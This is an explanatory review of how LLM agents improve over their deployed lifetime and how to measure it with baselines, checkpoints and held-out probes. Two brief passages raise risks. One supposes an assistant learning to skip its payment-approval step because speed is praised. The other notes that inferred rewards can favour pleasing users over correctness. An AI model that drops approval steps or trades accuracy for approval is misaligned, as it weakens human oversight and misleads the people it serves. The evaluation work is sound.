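# Lifelong Evolution of LLM Agents and How to Measure It

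## What it means for an agent to improve over its lifetime

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act and see the results. Lifelong evolution is the lasting improvement of one such agent after deployment, through its own experience, across many tasks. The subject belongs to an older field called continual or lifelong learning. Research in 1989 showed that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned before, as the benchmark paper *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts. In the 1990s, researchers adopted the wider goal of building systems that accumulate knowledge and use it to learn later things more easily. Since about 2023, the field has also included agents that shop online, write code or operate software.

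Suppose that an assistant serves the same finance team for a hundred sessions. In a typical session, somebody asks for last month's sales by region, and the assistant queries the company's database, builds a table and posts it to a shared folder. The language model inside the assistant, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), is the base model. Developers normally freeze those weights before release. A deployed chatbot that seems to remember its user is only consulting notes in a separate database, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer. According to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), updating the weights after each session is prohibitively expensive, and fine-tuning on a few recent interactions erodes a model's general abilities.

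The harness is everything around the base model that shapes the agent's behaviour: the system prompt (its standing instructions), memory, skill files and control code. Parts of the harness can change with use. For example, in session 3 the assistant reports sales before refunds, and a team member replies that finance always subtracts them. If the harness saves this correction and loads it in later sessions, it becomes part of the assistant's learned state, the part of the agent that its own experience has changed and that persists into later tasks. An episode is one complete attempt at one task. A task stream is the ordered sequence of tasks through which the agent carries its learned state. For simplicity, each session here holds one task, so the team's hundred sessions make a stream of a hundred tasks.

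*Continual Learning Exam* writes the whole process in one line:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the base model's weights, s for the learned state, e for the experience available at step n, and U for the procedure that uses experience to update the agent. When the weights are frozen, only s changes. For the finance assistant, U could simply be an instruction to write down any corrections at the end of a session.

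### Four things that go by the name of improvement

*Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) notes that papers use "self-evolution" for many different things. The same is true of "improvement". At least four kinds of event could lead the finance team to say its assistant has got better.

A successful retry is not in itself improvement over a lifetime. Suppose the assistant's query fails in session 50, and it reads the error message, fixes the query and delivers the table. If it keeps nothing from the experience, it starts session 51 where it started session 50. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) separates change during a task from change between tasks. *Learning to Self-Evolve* describes within-task methods as using more computation to gain accuracy on a single problem, with no transfer to the next. Within-task gains can still be large. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual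 LLM Improvement* (2026) reports that models making repeated attempts at the same problem, using only their own feedback, scored 7 to 9 per cent higher on average than methods that draw on experience from other tasks.

Gains from retrying also appear in tests of longer-term learning. *Continual Learning Exam* gives agents 120 chains of five professional assignments, and agents keep their learned state throughout. Allowing one revision after diagnostic feedback raised the share of assignments completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 configurations. The second attempt is the obvious source of this gain, but agents may also have kept useful notes from the feedback. And because an agent must pass one assignment to unlock the next, a successful revision can give it access to later assignments. The 5.3-point figure does not separate these effects.

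The developer may also supply a better base model. If the assistant can handle spreadsheets in session 60 that it used to garble, but only because of the new model, the previous fifty-nine sessions contributed nothing, and another team starting from scratch with that model would get the same benefit. Chen and colleagues therefore used one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in every experiment, so that differences between runs came from the updating method. A change of weights can still count if it comes from the agent rather than the developer. Gao and colleagues accept weight updates driven by an agent's own trajectories, and *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a line of work in which language models directly write changes to weights, including their own.

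The operator can also give the assistant more computation, by letting it reason for longer or search over several possible actions. This can raise accuracy from session 1 onwards, for as long as the extra computation continues. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) treats such techniques separately from changes to an agent's memory, tools and workflow, but in practice the two get mixed up. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* notes that a growing library of skills adds to what an agent reads or computes at every step, just as reasoning and search do. An assistant that loads forty pages of notes in session 100 does more computation per request than it did in session 1, and some of its gain may come from that extra computation. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes tests that separate real gains in behaviour from the effect of giving the model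 more context.

The remaining kind of change, lasting change from the agent's own experience, is the only one that is lifelong evolution. Gao and colleagues set three conditions for it: experience must drive the update, the update must have a persistent effect on what the agent does, and the system must have some means of exploring or starting to learn by itself. The refund note easily meets the first two. The third is harder to meet for an assistant that saves a correction only when somebody types "remember this". Gao and colleagues do not apply this condition strictly, since full autonomy is still an aspiration, and they describe a range from "proto-evolution" to "strong self-evolution". *Continual Learning Exam* describes similar levels. At the lowest, predefined rules determine what the agent keeps and when, and at the next, the agent decides. The paper places current products such as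 Claude Cowork and Codex at the lowest level, with signs of the second.

A lasting change to an agent is not always an improvement. *S3Gym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents explore games and then face stricter versions of them, assumes that collecting experience does not guarantee learning. In *PATH-Bench* (2026), three memory and skill systems beat a memory-free agent on coding tasks but did worse than it on tool-use tasks. The finance assistant's refund note could do similar harm if the next request came from the tax department, which wants the figures before refunds.

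### A broad definition and two narrow ones

*Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most demanding account of lifelong evolution. It presents an agent architecture for open networks where agents with different owners find one another and share work, and it defines lifelong evolution as improvement "across task performance, communication, and collaboration over time". By this definition, higher task scores can't make up for communication that doesn't improve. An agent that finishes a hundred sessions with higher task scores, but is no better at remembering, communicating, delegating or taking part socially, has in the paper's words "not truly evolved". The paper also calls for some of what an agent learns to be transferable, so that a new agent can take over its strategies and routines. The definition includes no scale for communication or collaboration, and no threshold for how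 much improvement is enough.

Two surveys define the goal through tasks alone. For Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents*, a task consists of an environment, a first observation and a goal, such as buying a laptop for under $1000. An agent's performance on task T, written J, is the total reward that it can expect to collect while attempting it. The aim is to find the policy π (the agent's way of choosing actions) with the largest sum over all the tasks:

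J(T₁, π) + J(T₂, π) + … + J(Tₙ, π)

Gao and colleagues look for an updating strategy instead. After each task the strategy turns the current agent, Πⱼ, into the next one, Πⱼ₊₁, on the basis of what happened and what feedback came back. With U as the score of an agent on a task, the strategy should maximise:

U(Π₀, T₀) + U(Π₁, T₁) + … + U(Πₙ, Tₙ)

The two sums treat lost skills differently. The first scores one policy on every task, so an assistant that masters invoices but gets worse at sales tables loses points on the tables. The second scores each version of the agent only on the task that arrives at that moment, so forgetting how to make a sales table doesn't lower the total if nobody asks for one again. Gao and colleagues address this gap by listing retention as a separate goal of evaluation. Chen and colleagues build retention into the objective by scoring the agent on every family of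 tasks at every point in the stream, so a lost skill lowers the average until the agent relearns it.

The broad definition is closer to what matters to the finance team. If every request still takes three rounds of clarification in session 100, or the assistant gives the auditors a file that nobody can interpret, a higher share of correct tables won't solve much of the team's daily trouble. Nie and colleagues cite a survey by Buyya and colleagues that found rapid progress on benchmarks but neglect of clear communication, adaptation to users' preferences and strategies for collaboration. Nie and colleagues also argue that no central training process can anticipate the particular mix of users, collaborators and projects that a deployed agent will meet.

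The narrow definitions have the advantage of being testable. A program can check whether a query returned the right figures, as often as necessary and without human judgment. Communication seldom has a right answer that a program can check. Chen and colleagues use two groups of tasks with the same tools, one in which the agent must ask the user for missing details and another that penalises needless questions. An evaluator who took more questions as a sign of better communication would misjudge the second group. The experiments in *Synergy* score only tasks, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they have run no controlled experiments on collaboration with outside agents and no formal studies of how users perceive the agent's continuity over time. The broad definition therefore covers much more than its proponents have so far gathered evidence for. Most benchmarks do not test even the narrow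 definitions over an agent's lifetime, though. Gao and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority reset the agent between tasks, which makes it impossible to see knowledge accumulate or decay.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. The score U can include anything an evaluator can measure, and Zheng and colleagues allow feedback in words, such as "Good job!", as long as someone converts it into a number. *Continual Learning Exam* already includes users' preferences among the things an agent must carry from one assignment to the next. The remaining disagreement is about trade-offs. Suppose the finance assistant's task score rises from 60 to 80 while its communication score stays at 50. An evaluator who averages the two would report an improvement from 55 to 65, but the assistant has not evolved under the definition in *Synergy*. Readers can take either view only if the two scores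 are reported separately.

### Questions that an evaluator can answer

To check the claim that an assistant has improved over a hundred sessions, we need to know what it is better at, on which tasks, compared with what, what resources it used, and what was left unchanged.

Identifying what an agent has become better at depends partly on scoring each ability separately, because improvement in one is not evidence of improvement in another. Fewer wrong tables would be a gain in task performance. Needing fewer messages to understand a request would suggest that the assistant communicates better, and fewer handovers that a colleague has to redo would suggest that it collaborates better.

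Comparing session 100 with session 1 is an unreliable way to measure improvement, because requests may have become easier, the team may have learned to phrase them better, or the developer may have replaced the base model. A fairer comparison uses a non-evolving baseline, which is the same agent run on the same stream of requests without keeping anything it learns. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls for matched comparisons of this kind, and Chen and colleagues subtract the score of the harness with which each run began. Suppose the assistant completes 60 per cent of early requests and 72 per cent of late ones, an apparent gain of 12 points. If the baseline completes 70 per cent of the same late requests, experience accounts for 2 of those points.

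The choice of tasks matters just as much, because an agent can do well on a repeated request by reusing what it stored the first time. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) therefore uses one set of interactions for learning and holds out two others, one of similar difficulty and one with stronger game opponents. For the finance team, the equivalents would be last month's table again, a table for a month the assistant has not yet seen, and a much messier set of accounts. The growth curves in *Synergy* come from repeated passes over fixed sets of tasks, so they mainly show improvement on repeated tasks. Zheng and colleagues also distinguish new goals in a familiar environment from tasks in a different environment, such as a move from a shopping site to a travel site.

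Learning also takes computation and human time, some of which is easy to leave out of the count. *Agent Plasticity* counts the model calls that an agent uses to gain experience and revise its stored material, including revisions that automatic checks reject. Gao and colleagues add the hours that people spend on review and correction. They propose a ratio called cost per gain, which divides total cost by the improvement over the baseline, with a small constant added to the improvement to prevent division by zero. If the finance team spent six hours correcting its assistant, an improvement of 12 points would take half an hour per point, and an improvement of 2 points would take three hours per point. The ratio is misleading when the gain is negative, because it falls below zero and a lower ratio is supposed to mean more efficient learning.

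An evaluator also needs a list of what should not change. It should include earlier skills, because agents can get worse at old tasks after learning from new ones (forgetting). It should also include any of the assistant's habits that the team relies on without thinking, such as asking before it sends a payment or saying when a figure is an estimate. If the team keeps praising speed, the assistant may learn to skip the approval step, and its task score could rise as a result. Researchers call this kind of gradual change value degradation when it makes an agent less safe, less honest or less faithful to its instructions. The evaluator should write the list before session 1, because afterwards it is easy to describe almost any change as intended.

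The team could then test, for example, the claim that after a hundred sessions, on the same base model, the assistant completes more of the team's new reporting requests than a copy that kept nothing from those sessions, and needs fewer clarifying messages to do so. The claim would also state that corrections have taken the team no more than six hours and that the assistant still asks before it sends a payment.

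## How agents learn from their own experience

An agent that learns from its work repeatedly attempts a task, receives feedback, updates its learned state, and uses that state in later tasks. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, divide the update into generating a candidate change, collecting evidence about it, and deciding whether to retain it. Suppose the finance assistant drafts a note saying that finance always subtracts refunds. It could test the note by redoing an old report and comparing the result with the version the team approved, and save the note only if the two matched.

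Many systems skip the testing. Systems also differ in when they update. Zhou and colleagues describe updates after a single action, after an event such as a failure, after a whole task, and after a batch of tasks. They also separate offline improvement, before an agent goes into use, from online improvement, during use. Lifelong evolution needs updates that continue during use. Two well-known methods, GEPA and Meta-Harness, began as offline methods, and researchers have since run them on task streams.

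For an evaluator, the most important design choice is where the agent stores what it learns. The agent can add to a collection of memories, rewrite its prompt, edit a workspace of prompts, skills and code, or change the base model's weights.

### Retrieved memories

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) gave agents a store of short written lessons. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description, and a main text that explains a strategy or a mistake to avoid. The store starts empty. When a task arrives, the system compares numerical representations of the requests to find past tasks with a similar meaning, then adds the matching lessons to the agent's instructions. When the task ends, a language model reads the record of what the agent did and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The system then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures,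 and simply adds these new lessons to the store.

On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 48.8 per cent of tasks with this memory and 40.5 per cent without it. With the memory, it also took an average of 8.3 steps instead of 9.7. The tasks arrived one after another, so the gain had to come from lessons learned on other tasks. Adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5 to 49.7 per cent.

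The judge was right only 72.7 per cent of the time on those shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found similar success rates for accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent, so the method can tolerate a fair amount of wrong feedback. Wrong feedback still leaves false lessons in the store, and an average success rate can't show how much harm each one does.

Memories are easy to add and take effect in the next task. A person can read them and delete a bad one without touching the rest. The main risk is retrieving the wrong memory, because two requests can look alike but need different treatment. The tax department's request for March sales reads almost exactly like the finance team's, but only finance wants refunds subtracted. Chen and colleagues had this problem with their two groups of tool-use tasks, which call for opposite habits in asking questions.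 Requests were as similar across the two groups as within each group, so no similarity threshold could have separated the two groups' memories. Their version of ReasoningBank also set no minimum similarity for retrieval, so an agent that met a new kind of task always received a memory from some other kind.

### Rewritten prompts and edited workspaces

With a rewritten prompt, the agent has nothing to look up, because every lesson is already in its instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that improves prompts by trial and error. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts, and each round proceeds as follows:

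1. The method picks a candidate and runs the system on a small batch of training tasks.
2. It collects the scores along with any written feedback, such as error messages from a program that failed to run.
3. A language model reads the record, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The method runs the revised prompt on the same small batch. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool and the method scores it on a larger validation set.

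GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from those that achieve the top score on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on more tasks. A prompt that is mediocre overall can still be chosen if it has solved something the others can't. Across four benchmarks, this rule produced an average gain of 12.44 points, while always revising the prompt with the best average score produced 6.05.

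The resulting prompts can be very specific. For a system that answers questions by searching for several documents in turn, GEPA started with a one-line prompt asking for a search query. It ended with a long set of instructions, including advice to search for the wider region when the first document covers only one small parish.

Such instructions are easy for people to inspect and can also work for other models. Prompts that GEPA developed with a small model, Qwen3 8B, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points when reused unchanged. But every rule applies to every task. If the finance assistant's prompt includes a rule to subtract refunds, the assistant will also subtract them for the tax department unless the rule names the exception. Space in the prompt is also limited, so adding advice on invoices may shorten or drop the earlier advice on sales tables. Chen and colleagues observed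 both problems when they ran GEPA on changing streams of tasks.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) extends the editing to the harness, the program around the model. A coding agent writes new versions of the harness while the base model stays frozen. The agent can read a folder containing the code, scores and full execution records of every earlier version. It searches this folder for the causes of failures, proposes new versions, and receives their results on a set of search tasks. The test tasks stay hidden until the end. A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

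The detailed records seem to matter a great deal. In a text-classification experiment, the median accuracy of the proposed harnesses was 34.6 per cent when the coding agent saw only code and scores, 34.9 per cent when it also received summaries, and 50.0 per cent when it could read the full records. The drawback is their length, since a single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

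Lee and colleagues searched for a good harness for one domain at a time. Between tasks, they reset whatever the harness had stored during use. Chen and colleagues adapted the method for continual learning by letting the coding agent edit a harness that persisted from task to task. For the finance assistant, such an edit could replace a written reminder about refunds with a program that always subtracts them correctly. But a faulty edit to shared code can break every task, so Chen and colleagues used an update gate, a rule for deciding whether to keep a proposed change. They accepted an edit only if it improved accuracy on validation tasks of the current kind, so the gate did not directly protect skills learned earlier in the stream.

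None of these methods changes the base model, so the agent may have gained a new ability or only become better at using one it already had. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) examines this by running the original and the optimised harness many times on the same test tasks and estimating the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the original harness solves a task after enough attempts, the base model could already do it, and the new harness has made success more reliable. For the finance team, this reliability would still be an improvement.

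### Changing the weights

An agent can also store what it learns in the base model. SEAL, a system reviewed by Zhou and colleagues, writes its own training material and uses it to adjust its weights. The updated model's performance then serves as a reward that trains the system to write more effective material.

Learning by changing the weights takes up no room in the prompt and needs no retrieval step, but it usually requires far more experience. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA, which rewrites prompts, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Qwen3 8B averaged 45.23 across six benchmarks before any learning. GRPO raised the average to 48.91 after 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA raised it to 54.85 with fewer than 4,000 on average. GRPO scored higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, 38 against 32, so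 the advantage of prompts does not hold for every task. The comparison with GRPO also covers only one small model.

The finance team might not be able to change the model's weights, since developers of the strongest models often don't let customers do so. Even where it is possible, a bad update is hard to repair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that weight updates are difficult to inspect and can damage unrelated skills. The operator can restore an older copy of the model, but that also discards everything useful the model has learned since. If the mistake is in a written note about refunds, the operator can fix it by deleting one line.

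Developers can combine weight updates with harness edits. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a model both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness, so it needs no outside model to propose the edits. On the text-classification task that Lee and colleagues used, the 8B model trained this way performed about as well as Meta-Harness. An evaluator of such a system would need to save both the weights and the harness at each checkpoint, because either could cause a change in behaviour.

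### The case for letting an agent manage the updates

ReasoningBank follows a fixed routine after every task, whatever went wrong. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent should instead decide what to change, when to change it and how. In their example, an agent that computes response times from a cloud platform's logs starts to fail when an update to the logging system renames a field. Retraining the model because of one renamed field would take a lot of computation. Saving a description of the failure takes little, but then the agent has to work out the fix again whenever the problem returns.

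The proposed solution is a separate "evolver" agent that works in four stages. It diagnoses the failure, plans which files to change, writes the change and its tests, and verifies the change. In this case, it might write a small adapter for the new log format and check that the old reports are still correct. The change takes effect only if it passes verification. The evolver can also decide that a failure was a temporary glitch and do nothing.

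One objection is that the agent could just reason for longer each time. Lin and colleagues reply that this makes sense for new problems but is wasteful for recurring ones. They reply similarly to the objection that an evolver uses too much compute. Both replies depend on how often a problem recurs. If writing and testing an adapter takes as much compute as improvising twenty fixes, the adapter saves nothing until the agent has used it more than twenty times.

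The evidence comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use tools and automatic tests check the results. Agents learned from 50 tasks and were then tested on 50 others. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 32 per cent of the test tasks with no learning, 46 per cent with a method that stores workflows from past attempts, and 64 per cent with the evolver. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86, 88 and 90 per cent respectively. Each of Sonnet's two-point gains is one task out of 50, so the evidence for the stronger model is very weak.

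Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model, acted as the evolver in these runs, so Haiku's large gain may have come from Sonnet's knowledge as well as from Haiku's own experience. Lin and colleagues found that larger evolvers led to larger gains, which fits this explanation, although a larger model may also be better at learning from the same records.

They also propose that agents will adapt better as developers use more computation for updates. Haiku's scores rose steadily as the evolver went from 1 to 12 update steps, but each step also gave it another ten episodes to learn from, so the experiment can't separate the effect of computation from that of experience. The case for checking updates is stronger. The researchers removed four parts in turn, and removing verification made the biggest difference. Without it, the agent accumulated faulty tools, some with syntax errors.

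### How Synergy learns from conversation

In most of these experiments, feedback came from a program or a set of labelled answers. The finance assistant instead gets feedback from its team, whose members may say "thanks", ask for a correction or move on without comment. Synergy, the architecture behind the broad definition of lifelong evolution, includes a method for learning from such reactions.

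After each task, Synergy saves an experience record. It contains the user's inferred intent, a condensed script of what the agent did, a digest of the full interaction, and a set of values that estimate how useful the record will be if the agent reuses it. A separate reward agent then reads the original request, the agent's actions and the next few messages in the conversation. It waits for several messages because a user may not notice a mistake straight away. The reward agent gives a score of −1, 0 or 1 on each of five dimensions:

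- **Outcome:** whether the task succeeded.
- **Intent:** whether the agent understood the request.
- **Execution:** whether it worked efficiently.
- **Orchestration:** whether it coordinated its tools and subagents well.
- **Expression:** whether it communicated the result effectively.

If the finance assistant misreads the request at first but then delivers a correct table, it might receive 1 for outcome and −1 for intent. The reward agent also gives a confidence score from 0 to 1 for its reading of the conversation.

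These rewards don't go to the new record. They go to the older records that Synergy retrieved to help with the task. Each of those has a value Q for each dimension, and Synergy updates it as follows:

new Q = (1 − αc) × old Q + αcr

Here r is the reward, c is the reward agent's confidence, and α is the learning rate, which controls how far one result can move the value. For a record with an outcome value of 0.30, a learning rate of 0.2, a confidence of 0.8 and a reward of 1, the product αc is 0.16, so the new value is 0.84 × 0.30 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.412. With a confidence of 0.2, the value would rise only to 0.328. With a confidence of 0.8 and a reward of −1, it would fall to 0.092.

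A reward of 0 also changes the value, which in the same example would fall from 0.30 to 0.252. A useful record therefore slowly loses value if users' reactions are neutral and the reward agent is confident that they are. Every retrieved record also receives the same reward. If Synergy retrieves three records and only one helps, the other two get the same reward, and it takes further tasks to tell which one was useful.

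When a new request arrives, Nie and colleagues first have the system draw up a shortlist of records with similar intents. It then ranks them with a score that has three parts:

Score = wₛ × similarity + w_q × value + β√(ln N / n)

The weights wₛ and w_q set how much similarity and learned value count. Learned value is a weighted sum of the five Q values. Synergy rescales both to show how far a record lies above or below the shortlist's average. The last part is a bonus for records the system has rarely used. N is the total number of times it has used the records, n is the number of times it has used this one (or 1 if it never has), and β sets the size of the bonus.

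For example, let both weights be 0.5, β be 0.2 and N be 100. An old record has a similarity of 1.0 and a value of −0.5, and Synergy has used it 40 times. Its score is 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.07 = 0.32. A newer record has a similarity of 0 and a value of 0.8, and Synergy has used it only twice. Its score is 0 + 0.4 + 0.30 = 0.70, so it ranks higher even though its original request was less like the current one. Synergy usually takes the records with the highest scores, but sometimes picks at random to keep exploring.

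ReasoningBank ranks its memories by similarity alone, so the learned value adds something it lacks. But the value only partly solves the problem of similar requests that need different treatment, because each record has one value per dimension, regardless of who is asking. If the refund record earns 1 from finance and −1 from the tax department equally often, its value will stay near zero, even though it is very useful to finance and harmful to the tax department. An inferred reward can also favour what pleases the user over what is correct.

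### Synergy's results

Nie and colleagues ran Synergy repeatedly through the same sets of tasks, adding to its experience after every task. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a problem in a software project. Synergy's score on it rose from 63.0 to 82.6 per cent over 15 passes with the model Qwen 3.5, and from 60.8 to 83.0 per cent over 12 passes with another model, Nex 1.1. On OpenRCA, which tests the diagnosis of faults in running systems, its score with Qwen 3.5 rose from 11.94 to 29.6 per cent over eight passes. In all three cases, more than 70 per cent of the gain came by the fifth pass.

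The reported end point is the best score from any pass, which slightly favours the method. If an agent had a fixed 80 per cent chance on each of 500 independent tasks, its score would vary by about 1.8 points from pass to pass, and the best of 15 passes would exceed the true rate by about 3 points. Chance variation of this size can't explain gains of around 20 points, and Nie and colleagues describe the curves as rising throughout.

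The repetition of tasks is a much bigger problem. From the second pass onwards, the store contains a script of the agent's previous attempt at the same task, and a search for similar intents is likely to find it. The agent can then repeat a fix that worked or avoid one that failed. Nie and colleagues say that the experiments could use either explicit benchmark scores or rewards inferred from dialogue, but they don't specify which they used. If the agent received the benchmark's score for each attempt, it could retry tasks on later passes with both its earlier attempts and their scores available.

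ReasoningBank offers a rough comparison with Synergy, because its memory helps with tasks the agent hasn't attempted before. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 34.2 to 38.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 54.0 to 57.4 per cent. These gains are smaller than Synergy's, as we would expect if much of Synergy's improvement came from remembering particular tasks, but differences in models and methods could also explain the gap.

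A further experiment, by Nie and colleagues, has a better baseline. It compared two identical agents, one of which was given experience from earlier runs on the OneMillion Benchmark, which covers professional work in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. The mean score was 20.64 without the experience and 48.44 with it, and the share of tasks with a negative score fell from 21.28 to 3.78 per cent. This is good evidence that the stored experience itself caused the improvement and that a new agent can use it. If so, a team of agents could also share one store.

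What the new agent inherited is less clear. Scores rose by between 22 and 33 points in all five fields, and Nie and colleagues conclude that Synergy had learned general strategies rather than memorising answers. But notes on particular tasks in each field would also raise the score in every field. The experience came from the same benchmark, and the paper describes no separation between the tasks that produced it and those used to test the agent. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested transfer to other benchmarks or domains, and that feedback may be sparser and less reliable in real use.

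None of these results bears directly on communication or collaboration. Nie and colleagues concede that collaboration with outside agents remains untested in controlled experiments, and the orchestration score covers only how Synergy manages its own tools and subagents. The method scores expression and intent after every task, but the published results don't show whether these scores rose over the passes. Even if they did, the reward agent that produces them also guides the learning, so an evaluator would need an independent measure to confirm the improvement.

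## Setting up a test of improvement over time

Synergy's scores rose over repeated passes through the same tasks, so they don't show how well the agent would handle new ones. An evaluator can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which tasks the agent will learn from, which will test it, and what to compare it with. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called EvoPathBench, in which agents trade in a simulated market based on public records from the Binance exchange. In each episode, the agent can place orders at three points, and its score is its return minus penalties for breaking risk limits.

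A test of this kind has six steps:

1. Fix the base model and the tools, so that only the learned state can change.
2. Choose the stream of tasks from which the agent will learn.
3. Save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent frozen at particular points in the stream, starting before the first task.
4. Test each frozen copy on held-out probes, which are tasks the agent never learns from.
5. Run controls on the same probes, to find out how much of any change comes from learning.
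6. Repeat the test with other random seeds and other task orders.

For the finance assistant, the first step is to use the same version of the base model throughout. Lin, Liu and colleagues ran experiments with two base models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, but used only one in each experiment.

### Choosing the stream

The order of tasks determines what a test can measure. The table shows how the finance team might build six types of task stream.

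| Stream | What the assistant works on | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated practice | Sales reports for five different months | Whether it can apply what it learned to a new month |
| Unrelated learning in between | Two sales reports, then an invoice, a payroll query and a travel claim | Whether it can still produce a sales report |
| Reversed rule | Three reports that subtract refunds, then two under a new policy that includes them | Whether it replaces the old rule |
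| Topic shift | Reports from one database, then from another | Whether it learns the new database without carrying over old assumptions |
| Workflow shift | Vague requests that need questions, then complete requests that don't | Whether it changes its way of working |
| Domain shift | Database reports, then work in a different kind of software | Whether learning one kind of work harms another |

EvoPathBench has three types of stream, which cover repeated practice, unrelated learning and reversed rules. Every stream has five learning episodes, drawn from six families of market conditions. In one family, prices follow a trend, and in another they return to an underlying value after a temporary shift. The other four feature high trading costs, sudden jumps, prices that react to other traders, and strict risk limits. The benchmark has 100 streams for each combination of stream type and family,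 or 1,800 in total. The agent never sees the family's name, so it has to work out the conditions from prices and results.

The shifts of topic, workflow and domain come from Chen and colleagues, who used much longer streams of 100 to 200 tasks. An agent learned from 50 tasks of one kind, then 50 of the next, without being told when the kind changed. A fourth stream combined all three shifts. Five trading episodes can show how well an agent retains one lesson after learning three others, but they are weak evidence of what happens over a hundred office sessions.

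When a test includes a reversed rule, the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether the new evidence cancels the old rule or only limits it. The assistant should replace the old rule if the company changes its refund policy, but only add an exception to it for the tax department's different needs.

### Checkpoints and held-out probes

EvoPathBench saves six checkpoints, K0 to K5, one before any learning and one after each episode. At each checkpoint, it runs a read-only copy of the agent on the probes. The copy's results never reach the agent that continues through the stream, so the benchmark can reuse a probe later without teaching the agent the answer.

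Which probe to use depends on the stream. After repeated practice, some EvoPathBench probes keep the familiar format but use new prices, while others change how the market information appears or which opponents the agent faces. For the finance team, a probe of the second type could use the usual sales data exported from a different accounting system. In streams with unrelated learning, the agent takes the same probe at K2, after two relevant episodes, and again at K5, after three more that are unrelated.

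When a rule reverses, the probe tests the new rule. The agent takes the probe at K3, before it has seen any evidence of the change, and again at K4 and K5. Lin, Liu and colleagues warn that a large improvement over these checkpoints may partly be recovery from a poor score at K3. An evaluator should therefore report the score at each checkpoint as well as the change in score.

Probes must also be separate from any tasks that the agent uses to check its own updates. Suppose the finance assistant tests each new note on the March accounts and keeps the note only if the result improves. The March accounts can then no longer serve as a probe, because the assistant has selected its notes for how well they work on those accounts.

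More frequent checkpoints require more testing but can reveal temporary changes. On the reversed-rule probes, SkillBoost, a method that rewrites a document of instructions, averaged 0.28 below the baseline at K3, 0.38 above it at K4, and almost exactly level with it at K5. This rise and fall could be chance, since no method's improvement on these probes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But an evaluator who tested only at the end would not have known to investigate it.

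Chen and colleagues tested the agent only after every 50 tasks, because testing after each update would have required many more test runs. Each time, they tested it on every kind of task, including kinds it hadn't reached yet. This let them detect interference, where learning one kind of task makes an agent worse at another that it hasn't reached.

### Two comparisons that identify the effect of learning

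Lin, Liu and colleagues make two comparisons to separate learning from other causes of a higher score. Within each comparison, both sides use the same probe and checkpoint.

The first uses the non-evolving baseline, which keeps nothing it learns:

gain over baseline = evolved agent's score − baseline's score

The second is a state-off test, which runs the evolved agent with its learned state switched off:

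contribution of learned state = evolved agent's score − its score with the state off

Suppose the finance assistant scores 62 on the probes before session 1 and 70 after session 100. The baseline also starts at 62 but ends at 65. With its learned state turned off, the assistant scores 66 after session 100. The raw gain is 70 − 62 = 8 points. The gain over the baseline is 70 − 65 = 5 points, so the other 3 points would have appeared without any learning. The contribution of the learned state is 70 − 66 = 4 points.

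The two comparisons give slightly different answers because the state-off score is one point higher than the baseline. If all the learning is in notes and the base model's weights are frozen, an assistant without its notes is the same as one that never kept any, so the two scores should differ only by chance. A gap larger than chance would explain might mean that turning the state off left something in place, such as a script the assistant had edited. The test can also break the agent. If the harness can't run without a notes file, the state-off score will be too low and the notes will seem more useful than they are.

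The state-off test is especially useful when an agent learns in several places. If the agent updates both its notes and its weights, switching off the notes and keeping the new weights shows how much the notes contribute. To measure what the new weights contribute, an evaluator would need a second test with the old weights restored and the notes left on.

Neither comparison alone shows that the agent has learned something general. Lin, Liu and colleagues credit an agent with a new ability only if the gain also appears on held-out probes and persists when the conditions change.

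### Noise mistaken for forgetting

The baseline also shows how easily an evaluator could mistake noise for forgetting. In EvoPathBench's streams with unrelated learning, the baseline takes the same probe at K2 and K5 and keeps nothing from the episodes in between, so it has nothing to forget. Yet Lin, Liu and colleagues found that it scored lower at K5 in 23.6 per cent of trials. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can make different trades in the same market.

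An evaluator who counts every drop in score as forgetting and every rise as zero can mistake chance variation for forgetting. Suppose an assistant that learns nothing has a 70 per cent chance of producing a correct report each time. The chance that it succeeds at the first checkpoint and fails at the second is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 per cent. The chance of the opposite is the same, so its average score doesn't change. But because the evaluator counts only the drops, the assistant will seem to have lost 21 points on average.

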